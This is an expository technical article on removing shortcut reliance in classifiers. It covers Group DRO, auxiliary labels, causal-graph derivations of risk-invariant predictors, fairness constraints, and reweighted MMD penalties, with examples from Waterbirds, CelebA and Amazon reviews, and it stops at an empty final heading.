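# Removing shortcut dependence with auxiliary labels and concept annotations instead of full group labels

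## Shortcuts, groups and the kinds of side information

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples, and they can use anything in the input that predicts the label. A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data, but whose association with the label can change at test time. Shortcut learning is a trained model's reliance on such a feature. Much of the literature uses the terms "spurious correlation" or "spurious attribute" for the same thing.

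*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes several examples of shortcuts. Networks that recognised cows on grassland failed on cows at a beach, because grass had predicted the label "cow" well enough in training. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others.

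An ordinary test would not have exposed either fault, since people usually test a classifier on examples held back from the same collection, where the shortcut still works. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to use location. But shape, location and the number of white pixels each work as a rule for classifying the training set and any test set drawn in the same way, so the data alone don't identify shape as the intended rule. Separating the shortcut from the intended feature therefore requires further information or an assumption.

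### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most methods in this field are first tested on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The classifier has to identify the type of bird, but it can use the background as a shortcut because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

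A group is the set of examples that share one class and one shortcut value. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, with these training sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Papers differ in which groups they assign these counts to. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, lists the same four counts. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) also list them but swap the two types of bird, which makes waterbirds on water the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. The other counts then follow from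 the 95% rule, since 56 is 5% of 1,113 waterbirds and 184 is 5% of 3,682 landbirds.

CelebA, the other standard image dataset, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's sex. Idrissi and colleagues count 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, against 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond. This means 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, an association that occurs naturally in the photographs.

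### High average accuracy, low worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the model $f$ that minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of error. Take a rule that ignores the bird and goes by the background alone. On the Waterbirds training set it is right 4,555 times out of 4,795, or 95% of the time, and it is wrong on every single one of the other 240 images. The average hardly registers this. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is zero.

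Real networks end up somewhere between this rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds average can stay high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so a model could misclassify 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is not far from what the pure background rule would give.

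The fully trained network classified all its Waterbirds training images correctly, including the 56 awkward ones, but it learned little from those 56 that carried over to new images. Making the network larger does not solve this problem. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit all its training data can improve average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the minority groups.

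Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM models on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on images of birds against a plain grey background. A model with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another model, trained without any minority examples, went from 38.4% to 94%. Both models had learned to tell the birds apart but gave the background too much weight in their predictions. If that weighting is most of the problem, a modest amount of information about the shortcut might be enough to correct it.

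ERM's worst-group accuracy depends on how it is tuned, so a gain over ERM in one paper may not be a gain over the ERM in another. With a broad search over training settings, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% worst-group accuracy from ERM on Waterbirds, though they chose the settings on validation data that had group labels.

### What group labels do, and what they cost

A group label says which group an example is in. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

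$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps one weight per group, and the weights sum to one. At each step it draws an example, computes the loss, raises the weight of that example's group by more the higher the loss is, rescales the weights, and then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore come to dominate training. Every step needs the group label of the example at hand. The finished model does not take the label as an input, so nobody has to supply it at test time.

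Group DRO does little for a network that can fit all its training examples, because if the loss is near zero on every example, the worst group's loss is near zero too. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ERM. A strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Adding an adjustment for small groups raised it to 90.5% on Waterbirds but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

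Much simpler methods that use the same labels come close to Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues discarded training examples until every group was the same size as the smallest, then ran ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, and worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for Group DRO in the same experiments. Group DRO kept a clear lead on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but on Waterbirds most of the benefit seems to come from having the labels, regardless of how they are used.

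To produce group labels, someone must know that the shortcut exists, define the values it can take, and mark every example. The first step may be the hardest, because a developer who has never noticed the metal tokens will not ask anyone to record them. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *NeuronTune* that training with group labels deals only with the shortcut someone specified beforehand. Defining the values takes judgement, since a photograph of a lake shore has both land and water in it. Marking the examples is "a costly human endeavour", in the words of Idrissi and colleagues, and it yields few examples from the groups that matter most. An annotator who wants the 56 waterbirds on land has to go through all 1,113 waterbirds to find them.

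The benchmarks don't show how much work it takes to label groups. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were known because they were pasted in when the dataset was made, and CelebA came with its attributes already annotated.

### Six kinds of side information

Zheng and colleagues sort the remedies into supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, by how much they depend on group labels. This scheme has no obvious place for a method that relies on someone naming the shortcut, or showing what it looks like, without marking any training examples. It is more useful to sort the remedies by what a person has to supply.

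| What a person supplies | For a bird classifier | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary label on every example | Land or water, for every training photograph | Which variable is the shortcut, and its value each time |
| Several candidate metadata fields | Site, date and camera of every photograph | Only that some field probably tracks the shortcut |
| Shortcut labels on a fraction of the data | Land or water, for a few hundred photographs | Which variable it is, and its value in those photographs |
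| A concept set from elsewhere | Scenes with and without water, no birds needed | Which concept it is, and what it looks like |
| The shortcut's name and values | The words "land background" and "water background" | Which variable it is, and the values it can take |
| Nothing | Bird labels only | Nothing |

An auxiliary label is a label other than the target that records a factor such as background, scanner or sex, and is available in training but not needed at test time. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) denote it $V$ in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* and note that it often comes as metadata. A concept set is a collection of examples with and without a concept that a human has named. The name alone can be enough when another model, trained on images and text, can identify which examples contain the concept or alter the images.

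Methods that use no side information rely on an assumption instead. The best-known example, *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with several times as much weight on those examples. The assumption is that the first model relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes fall mainly in the groups where the shortcut misleads. NeuronTune suppresses units that are typically more active on misclassified examples of a class than on correctly classified ones, then retrains the last layer.

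How much accuracy drops without shortcut labels depends on the dataset. In *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) ran their method with shortcut labels on all training and validation data, and again with none. Worst-group accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.2% on CelebA, but only from 90.2% to 89.9% on Waterbirds. However, the Waterbirds validation set was built with balanced backgrounds within each class, a form of help that a practitioner would not have.

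### An auxiliary label on every example is a full group label

Papers often obscure the fact that a method that needs the shortcut's value on every training example needs the same annotation as Group DRO. Group DRO trains on triples of input, class and group, $(x,y,g)$, while Makar and colleagues train on triples of input, class and auxiliary label, $(x,y,v)$. A group is one class combined with one shortcut value, so $g$ is the pair $(y,v)$. For example, a photograph's group is known once it is labeled as a waterbird on a land background. If a method that needs $v$ on every training example costs less than Group DRO, the reason must be something other than the kind of annotation it uses.

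Makar and colleagues offer another reason. They start from a causal graph of how the label and the shortcut produce the input, derive a penalty from it, and argue that this penalty lets a model learn from fewer examples.

The equivalence no longer holds when the auxiliary label records only an attribute correlated with the shortcut. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the person's sex and gave Group DRO a label for wearing lipstick, plus four distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. These five binary attributes and the hair label make 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when Group DRO used sex and 37.8% for ERM. The imperfect label kept most of the gain here, though lipstick is an unusually good proxy for sex.

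### Four ways to save annotation

"Less annotation" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A method may need fewer examples than a rival to reach the same accuracy. If it needs 1,000 fully labelled photographs where the rival needs 5,000, it saves 4,000 shortcut labels, even though every photograph it uses still needs one. Plotting each method's accuracy against the size of its training set can test such a claim.

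A method may instead need extra labels on fewer examples, and learn from the rest with class labels alone. Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network with ERM, then refit only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Finding that set takes more work than its size suggests, because some groups are rare. For example, a random draw of 500 images from the Waterbirds training set would contain about six waterbirds on land.

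With a concept set, the concept labels are on separate data, so nobody has to annotate the training examples for the concept, and one collection of water scenes could serve several classifiers. However, water has to look similar enough in the scenes and the bird images for what the model learns from the scenes to apply to the birds.

Finally, the labels may already exist. A hospital that stores the scanner's identity with each X-ray has an auxiliary label for every example, and combining it with the diagnosis gives full group labels. There is then little reason to do without them, and Group DRO can use them as readily as any newer method.

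## The causal model behind auxiliary labels

Group DRO uses group labels only to find where the loss is high. An auxiliary label can do more if we assume something about how the data were generated. Makar and colleagues express that assumption as a causal graph. They use the graph to derive the classifier that would be best if the shortcut had no association with the label, and show that it is also the one to aim for however that association changes.

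### The graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the one can change the other. Makar and colleagues assume the graph

$$Y \rightarrow X^{*} \rightarrow X \leftarrow V, \qquad Y \leftrightarrow V.$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $V$ the auxiliary label and $X$ the input, and both labels take two values. In a bird photograph, the type of bird ($Y$) and the background ($V$) together produce the pixels ($X$). The problem is therefore anti-causal: the label helps to produce the input, as a disease affects how an X-ray looks. $X^{*}$ is the part of the input through which $Y$ acts, such as the bird's shape and plumage. An unknown function $e$ recovers it exactly from the input, $X^{*}=e(X)$. The two-headed arrow means that $Y$ and $V$ are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation usually comes from an unobserved third factor, such as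 where the photograph was taken.

A graph like this implies which variables are independent. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. Holding a variable on the path fixed closes the path, unless two arrowheads meet at that variable. In that case, the path starts out closed, and holding the variable fixed opens it. One path between $X^{*}$ and $V$ runs through $X$, where two arrowheads meet, and another runs through $Y$. The path through $X$ is already closed, and holding $Y$ fixed closes the other. Among waterbirds, for example, the bird's appearance is therefore independent of the background.

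### Changing the association

The training data come from a distribution $P_s$. Makar and colleagues want a classifier that also works on every distribution $P_t$ of the form

$$P_s(X \mid X^{*},V)\,P_s(X^{*}\mid Y)\,P_s(Y)\,P_t(V\mid Y).$$

Only the last factor differs from training. The share of waterbirds on water, 95% in the Waterbirds training set, can take any value from 0 to 100%, and so can the share of landbirds on land. What the birds look like, how bird and scene combine into a photograph, and how common each class is all stay the same.

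The causal model keeps the class frequencies $P(Y)$ fixed, although they often change in practice, because a change in $P(Y)$ affects even a classifier that ignores the shortcut. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given the input depends on how common the class is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this difficulty for anti-causal text classification, where the best prediction can change even when $P(X\mid Y)$ stays stable. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, note that the theory could also cover changing class frequencies, but this would require reweighting the risk.

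The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss, $R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. A risk-invariant predictor has the same risk on every distribution in the family. Makar and D'Amour split the risk up by group:

$$R_{P_t}(f)=\sum_{y}P_s(y)\sum_{v}P_t(v\mid y)\,R_{vy},$$

where $R_{vy}$ is the average loss on examples with label $y$ and shortcut value $v$. The group losses are the same across the family, and only the weights $P_t(v\mid y)$ change. Since these can take any value, the risk stays constant exactly when $R_{0y}=R_{1y}$ in each class. A risk-invariant bird classifier therefore has the same loss on waterbirds on land as on waterbirds on water.

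A risk-invariant predictor may still do much worse on waterbirds than on landbirds, so risk invariance does not guarantee good worst-group accuracy. A classifier that gives every photograph the same probability is risk-invariant, but it cannot tell the two kinds of bird apart. The goal has to be the *optimal* risk-invariant predictor, which is the one with the lowest risk.

### Why the unconfounded distribution gives the right classifier

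One member of the family has no association between label and shortcut. Makar and colleagues call it the unconfounded distribution, $P^{\circ}$, and define it by $P^{\circ}(V\mid Y)=P_s(V)$. In Waterbirds, 26% of training images have a water background, so under $P^{\circ}$ 26% of the waterbirds and 26% of the landbirds would be on water.

A toy example shows why the unconfounded distribution matters. Suppose a photograph contains just two cues, shape and background, and the classes are equally common. In training, shape matches the class 90% of the time and background 95%, with independent errors within each class. When the cues disagree, the background is about twice as likely to be right ($0.95\times0.10$ against $0.05\times0.90$), so the most accurate classifier on the training distribution uses only the background. Its accuracy is 95% on that distribution, 50% under the unconfounded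 distribution, and 5% if the association reverses. The most accurate classifier under the unconfounded distribution uses shape, and its accuracy is 90% on every distribution in the family.

The general proof takes four steps.

1. Under $P^{\circ}$ the two-headed arrow is gone, so the only path from $Y$ to $X$ runs through $X^{*}$. Once $X^{*}$ is fixed, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label: $\mathbb{E}_{P^{\circ}}[Y\mid X]=\mathbb{E}_{P^{\circ}}[Y\mid X^{*}]$. With the logistic loss, this conditional probability is the prediction with the lowest risk, so the best predictor under $P^{\circ}$ depends on $X^{*}$ alone.
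2. Because $X^{*}=e(X)$, a classifier that receives only the input can compute this prediction. Call it $f^{*}(X)$.
3. The loss of $f^{*}$ depends only on $X^{*}$ and $Y$. Their joint distribution is $P_s(X^{*}\mid Y)P_s(Y)$ throughout the family, so $f^{*}$ is risk-invariant.
4. Let $g$ be any other risk-invariant predictor. Then for every $P$ in the family, $R_P(g)=R_{P^{\circ}}(g)\ge R_{P^{\circ}}(f^{*})=R_P(f^{*})$. No risk-invariant predictor beats $f^{*}$ anywhere.

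On the training distribution, the argument would fail at step 1, because the path $Y\leftrightarrow V\rightarrow X$ is open there and the background improves the prediction. Step 3 requires much weaker assumptions than the other steps. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that any text classifier that depends only on the label-relevant content has constant risk, whether or not it is optimal.

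The proof reduces a problem about unknown test distributions to ordinary learning on a single distribution, but no samples from that distribution are available. The proof concerns the ideal predictor and does not by itself establish how many training examples a network needs to approximate that predictor.

### Which independence to require

A training method cannot check directly whether a network uses only $X^{*}$, since $e$ is unknown. It can check whether the network's predictions, or the representation behind them, are independent of $V$. The graph implies two such independences for $f^{*}$:

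$$f^{*}(X)\perp V \ \text{ under } P^{\circ}, \qquad f^{*}(X)\perp V \mid Y \ \text{ under every } P \text{ in the family.}$$

The marginal independence on the left holds only once the label and shortcut are no longer correlated, but the conditional independence on the right also holds in the raw training data because it involves only comparisons within a class.

Requiring marginal independence on the raw data is a mistake. In the toy example, the shape classifier does not use the background and outputs a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 that the bird is a waterbird. Its average output is 0.82 for waterbirds and 0.18 for landbirds on either background. But 95% of the training photographs with water show waterbirds, so its average output is about 0.79 with water and 0.21 with land. A penalty on that difference would push the network away from the correct classifier. Makar and D'Amour prove more generally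 that whenever $Y$ and $V$ are correlated and the average output of $f^{*}$ differs between classes, $f^{*}$ is not independent of $V$.

Conditional independence is the stronger of the two valid constraints. If predictions are independent of $V$ given $Y$, the losses $R_{0y}$ and $R_{1y}$ are equal in each class, so the model is risk-invariant. Marginal independence under $P^{\circ}$ does not imply conditional independence, because a dependence on $V$ among waterbirds can cancel an opposite one among landbirds. Makar and colleagues nevertheless enforce marginal independence, on training data reweighted to mimic $P^{\circ}$, partly because it avoids splitting each small batch of examples by class.

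### Other causal structures need other constraints

All of this assumes that the label helps to produce the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) also covers problems where the input helps to produce the label. It begins with a requirement on single examples. Let $X(v)$ be the input that would have arisen had the auxiliary variable been $v$ and all else the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(v))=f(X(v'))$ for all $v$ and $v'$, so that the same bird gets the same prediction in front of a forest as in front of a lake.

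Nobody observes both versions of a natural photograph or a review, so Veitch and colleagues derive independences that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The independences depend on two facts about the problem.

Prediction tasks can differ in the direction of causation between text and label. Predicting a film's star rating from a review is anti-causal, since the writer's opinion shapes the text. Predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful is causal, since the readers vote after reading it.

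The other is how the association came about. Under confounding, a common cause affects both variables. For example, book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be quicker to vote reviews helpful. Under selection, an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both variables. If a film needs 100 reviews to be included, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts rating within the dataset.

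| Direction | Origin of the association | What invariant predictions satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | $f(X)\perp V\mid Y$ |
| Causal | Confounding, no selection | $f(X)\perp V$ |
| Causal | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious | $f(X)\perp V\mid Y$ |

"Purely spurious" means that, given $V$ and the part of the input that $V$ doesn't affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

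The rule about arrowheads explains the two causal rows. In the helpfulness problem, the text and the confounder both have arrows into $Y$, so the path from the sentiment-free part of the text to $V$ is closed unless $Y$ is held fixed. With selection, the path runs through $Y$ to the selection event, and $V$ also has an arrow into that event. Looking only at selected examples opens the path, and holding $Y$ fixed closes it.

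Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice between the marginal and conditional penalties matters by training BERT, a language model, with each one on Amazon reviews. They used the star rating, a stand-in for sentiment, as the auxiliary label. The causal task was to predict helpfulness, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. In training, the label being predicted agreed with sentiment in only 30% of cases. When this rate changed at test time, the accuracy of unpenalised models fell steeply, and on the causal task it was below chance once agreement reached 80%. On each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust models.

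The wrong penalty could do harm. The researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions moved. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made models more sensitive to the swaps. On MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction", the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered average accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

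Satisfying the right independence doesn't prove that a model is counterfactually invariant, because invariance must hold for each example and independence only describes the distribution as a whole. In a synthetic test, Veitch and colleagues attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", then switched the suffixes. With the conditional penalty, the predicted label changed for 1.4% of reviews. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and accuracy was very low. The gap between independence and invariance seems small in this test, although a suffix is a much simpler shortcut than sentiment.

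Later work has extended the conditional constraint to other auxiliary variables. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library, applies it to the source of the data, such as the institution a record came from. If predictions are independent of the source given the label, the risk doesn't change when the label becomes more or less common at each source, as long as the label's overall frequency stays the same.

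### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Fairness research arrived at the same two constraints in a different way. There, $V$ is a protected attribute such as sex. Demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same for both sexes, which follows if $f(X)\perp V$. Equalised odds requires the average prediction to be the same for both sexes within each true class, which follows if $f(X)\perp V\mid Y$. Neither criterion involves causes, and people usually choose between them on ethical or legal grounds.

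Makar and D'Amour show that in an anti-causal problem the choice also affects robustness. Their example is detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those patients were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men therefore had pneumonia. Demographic parity would require the same average predicted risk for women and men, which a perfect diagnosis would violate. Equalised odds would require only that sick women and sick men get similar predictions, and that healthy women and healthy men do too.

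The proofs follow from the graph. Any predictor whose outputs are independent of sex given the diagnosis is risk-invariant, and the optimal risk-invariant predictor has this property. That predictor violates demographic parity whenever sex and disease are correlated. Makar and D'Amour report that, in their experiments, models closer to equalised odds also performed more evenly across test sets with different associations. They found no such relationship for demographic parity.

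This changes the usual argument that fairness reduces accuracy. On the training distribution, a model that uses sex as a clue will be more accurate, at 95% against 90% in the toy example. But if the aim is the lowest risk that holds across the whole family, requiring equalised odds does not make that risk any higher. The conclusion depends on the graph, since Veitch and colleagues find that in a causal problem with confounding, counterfactual invariance implies demographic parity instead. They leave open whether causal structure is a sound basis for choosing a fairness criterion.

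### When the auxiliary variable influences the label

Suppose $V$ is a patient's age and age itself raises the risk of the disease. Older patients will then have the disease more often in every hospital, so signs of age in the X-ray will help a classifier everywhere. The family of test distributions no longer fits either, because changing the age distribution of the patients also changes how common the disease is.

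Veitch and colleagues give an extreme case in which the input reveals $V$ and the label equals $V$. A classifier that reads off $V$ is then perfect in every setting, but a counterfactually invariant one can only make a constant prediction. The helpfulness votes give a less artificial case. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers may find it more helpful for that reason. Sentiment then affects the label through the text. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether a model should use that route, since this can't be determined from the graph.

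### When the intended feature cannot be recovered

The assumption $X^{*}=e(X)$ fails if the shortcut variable changes how the label appears in the input. Makar and D'Amour think the assumption is plausible for pneumonia, which looks much the same in women and men. They contrast this with heart conditions, which look very different in a child's electrocardiogram than in an adult's. A cardiologist would want to know the patient's age before reading the trace, and a model that has to ignore age loses necessary information.

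*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) contains a small example with the same structure. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A visible effect of the label equals it when a second variable is 0, but is wrong with probability $p$ when that variable is 1. The invariant predictor is the constant ½, with a squared-error risk of 0.25. A classifier that uses both variables has a risk of at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, or 0.09 if $p$ is 0.1. Its risk varies with how often the second variable is 1 but is always lower than the invariant predictor's, so requiring the same risk in every environment leads to a worse predictor here.

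A milder problem arises when $X^{*}$ and $V$ are correlated within a class. Geese spend more time on land than loons do, so in real photographs plumage would predict the background even among waterbirds. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are too conservative in such cases and discard useful information. This problem is largely absent from the Waterbirds dataset because its backgrounds are pasted in.

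### When some combinations never occur

Overlap means that every combination of label and shortcut value that can occur at test time also occurs in training. Waterbirds barely satisfies this condition, with only 56 waterbirds on land in its training set. Without overlap, the training data may contain nothing that separates the shortcut from the intended feature.

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) measured what happens as the data approach that point in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*. In their simulation, a network predicts a sound from a list of numbers that stands for a video. The sound depends on which of eight events occurs and on the distance to the source. The video also contains one of eight appearances, which doesn't affect the sound but is easier to read than the event. In training, the appearance matches the event with probability $\rho$ and is random otherwise. At test time it is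 always random. The table gives the test mean squared error after different amounts of training.

| Training steps | $\rho=0.80$ | $\rho=0.90$ | $\rho=0.95$ | $\rho=0.99$ | $\rho=1.00$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Up to a correlation of 0.95, more training weakens the shortcut until little of it is left. At 0.99 the shortcut is strong early on but has almost gone by 6,000 steps. At 1.00 more training strengthens it. Xu and colleagues prove that with perfect correlation, a rule based on appearance and a rule based on the event have exactly the same training risk, so minimising that risk does not favour either rule. Using a network with 400 times as many parameters didn't help, and test error rose from 0.173 to 0.184.

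The recovery at 0.99 is probably more complete than it would be with real data. The simulation generates new training batches as it runs, so longer training also adds new mismatched examples, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds sees the same few waterbirds on land repeatedly. Still, Sagawa and colleagues found a change in the same direction on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was far higher at the end of training than after one pass.

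Perfect correlation does not guarantee failure, because without overlap the outcome depends on which feature is easier to learn. When Xu and colleagues made the event much easier to read, the test error at $\rho=1$ fell from 0.2632 to 0.0027, because the network then used the event anyway. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without any minority examples also did not fail completely on its worst group.

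Overlap can also be missing for only some of the classes. When Xu and colleagues tied appearance perfectly to four of the eight events and left it random for the rest, the test error was 0.0488 on the tied events and 0.0012 on the others. An auxiliary label would not have helped with the tied events, because it has only one value within each of them, which leaves no examples with different values to compare. Someone would have to collect examples of the missing combinations or make them by editing the inputs.

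## Reweighting the data and penalising dependence on the auxiliary label

We cannot collect photographs from the unconfounded distribution $P^{\circ}$, but we can imitate such a sample if every training example has an auxiliary label. Makar and colleagues weight the training examples so that label and shortcut look independent, and penalise the network when its representation differs between the two values of the auxiliary label. They combine the two because weighting alone gives noisy estimates and the penalty alone pulls the network away from the right classifier.

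### Weights that imitate the unconfounded distribution

An example with label $y$ and auxiliary label $v$ gets the weight

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P_s(y)\,P_s(v)}{P_s(y,v)}.$$

The numerator of $u(y,v)$ is how common the combination of label $y$ and shortcut value $v$ would be if label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in training. A group with average loss $R_{vy}$ then contributes $P_s(y,v)\,u(y,v)\,R_{vy}=P_s(y)\,P_s(v)\,R_{vy}$ to the weighted risk, which is the same as its contribution under $P^{\circ}$. The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk under $P^{\circ}$.

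Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and the two agree in 90% of photographs.

| Group | Share of photographs | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 5 | 25% |

The weights balance the groups, but half of the total weight rests on a tenth of the photographs. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i u_i)^2/\sum_i u_i^2$, is a standard measure of the resulting loss of precision. The average weight here is 1 and the average squared weight is $0.9\times0.31+0.1\times25\approx2.78$, so the effective sample size is $n/2.78$, or 36% of $n$. If losses vary about equally within each group, 1,000 weighted photographs estimate the risk about as precisely as 360 photographs from $P^{\circ}$ would.

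Reweighting works less well on the original Waterbirds training set. Its 56 waterbirds on land get a weight of 14.7 each and make up 17% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 1,190 out of 4,795. A classifier fitted with these weights depends heavily on which 56 birds were sampled. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every combination of label and auxiliary label must occur in the data, because a missing combination would have infinite weight.

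Weights also do little for a network that can fit every training example, for the same reason that Group DRO does little.

### The penalty on the representation

The network is $f(x)=h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ computes the representation and $h$ predicts from it. Under $P^{\circ}$ the intended feature $X^{*}$ is independent of the background, so a representation that keeps only $X^{*}$ has the same distribution in photographs with water as in photographs with land. Makar and colleagues penalise the distance between the representation's distributions in these two groups of photographs.

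Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a set $\Omega$ of functions,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\Omega,P,Q)=\sup_{\omega\in\Omega}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\omega(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\omega(Z')]\big).$$

The MMD is the largest difference in average value that any function in $\Omega$ can produce between the two distributions. If $\Omega$ held only linear functions, the MMD would compare only the means. Makar and colleagues use a much richer set, defined by a kernel, for which the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

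The kernel also makes the MMD easy to estimate. It is a similarity score $k(\phi,\phi')$ that equals 1 for two identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of photographs with water, plus the average similarity between pairs with land, minus twice the average similarity between a photograph with water and one with land. In the weighted version, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. The network then minimises

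$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2\big(P^{u}_{\phi_0},P^{u}_{\phi_1}\big),$$

where $P^{u}_{\phi_v}$ is the weighted distribution of representations with auxiliary label $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The causal graph implies that a marginal penalty needs reweighted data, and a perfect bird recogniser illustrates why. Suppose the representation maps every waterbird to one point and every landbird to another, with similarity $k$ between the points. If waterbirds appear in a share $p$ of the photographs with water and a share $q$ of those with land, the squared MMD is $2(p-q)^2(1-k)$. In the example above, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ before weighting, so the squared MMD is $1.28(1-k)$ even though the representation contains nothing about the background. After weighting, $p=q=0.5$ and the squared MMD is zero. Without weights, the network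 can only lower the penalty by making the representations of the two kinds of bird more similar or by encoding the background in a way that offsets the difference between them.

More data would not remove this bias. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the optimal risk-invariant predictor has an unweighted MMD above some positive threshold whenever the training distribution is not $P^{\circ}$. A penalty strong enough to push the unweighted MMD below that threshold therefore excludes the optimal predictor.

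The conditional penalty compares backgrounds within each class. It needs no weights, but it has to split every batch by class. If 10% of the photographs in a batch of 16 are waterbirds, its waterbird term is computed from about two examples. In Makar and colleagues' experiments on bird images, the conditional penalty gave much lower accuracy than the weighted marginal penalty at a batch size of 16, and its results varied more between runs at every batch size tested.

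### Choosing a model in two steps

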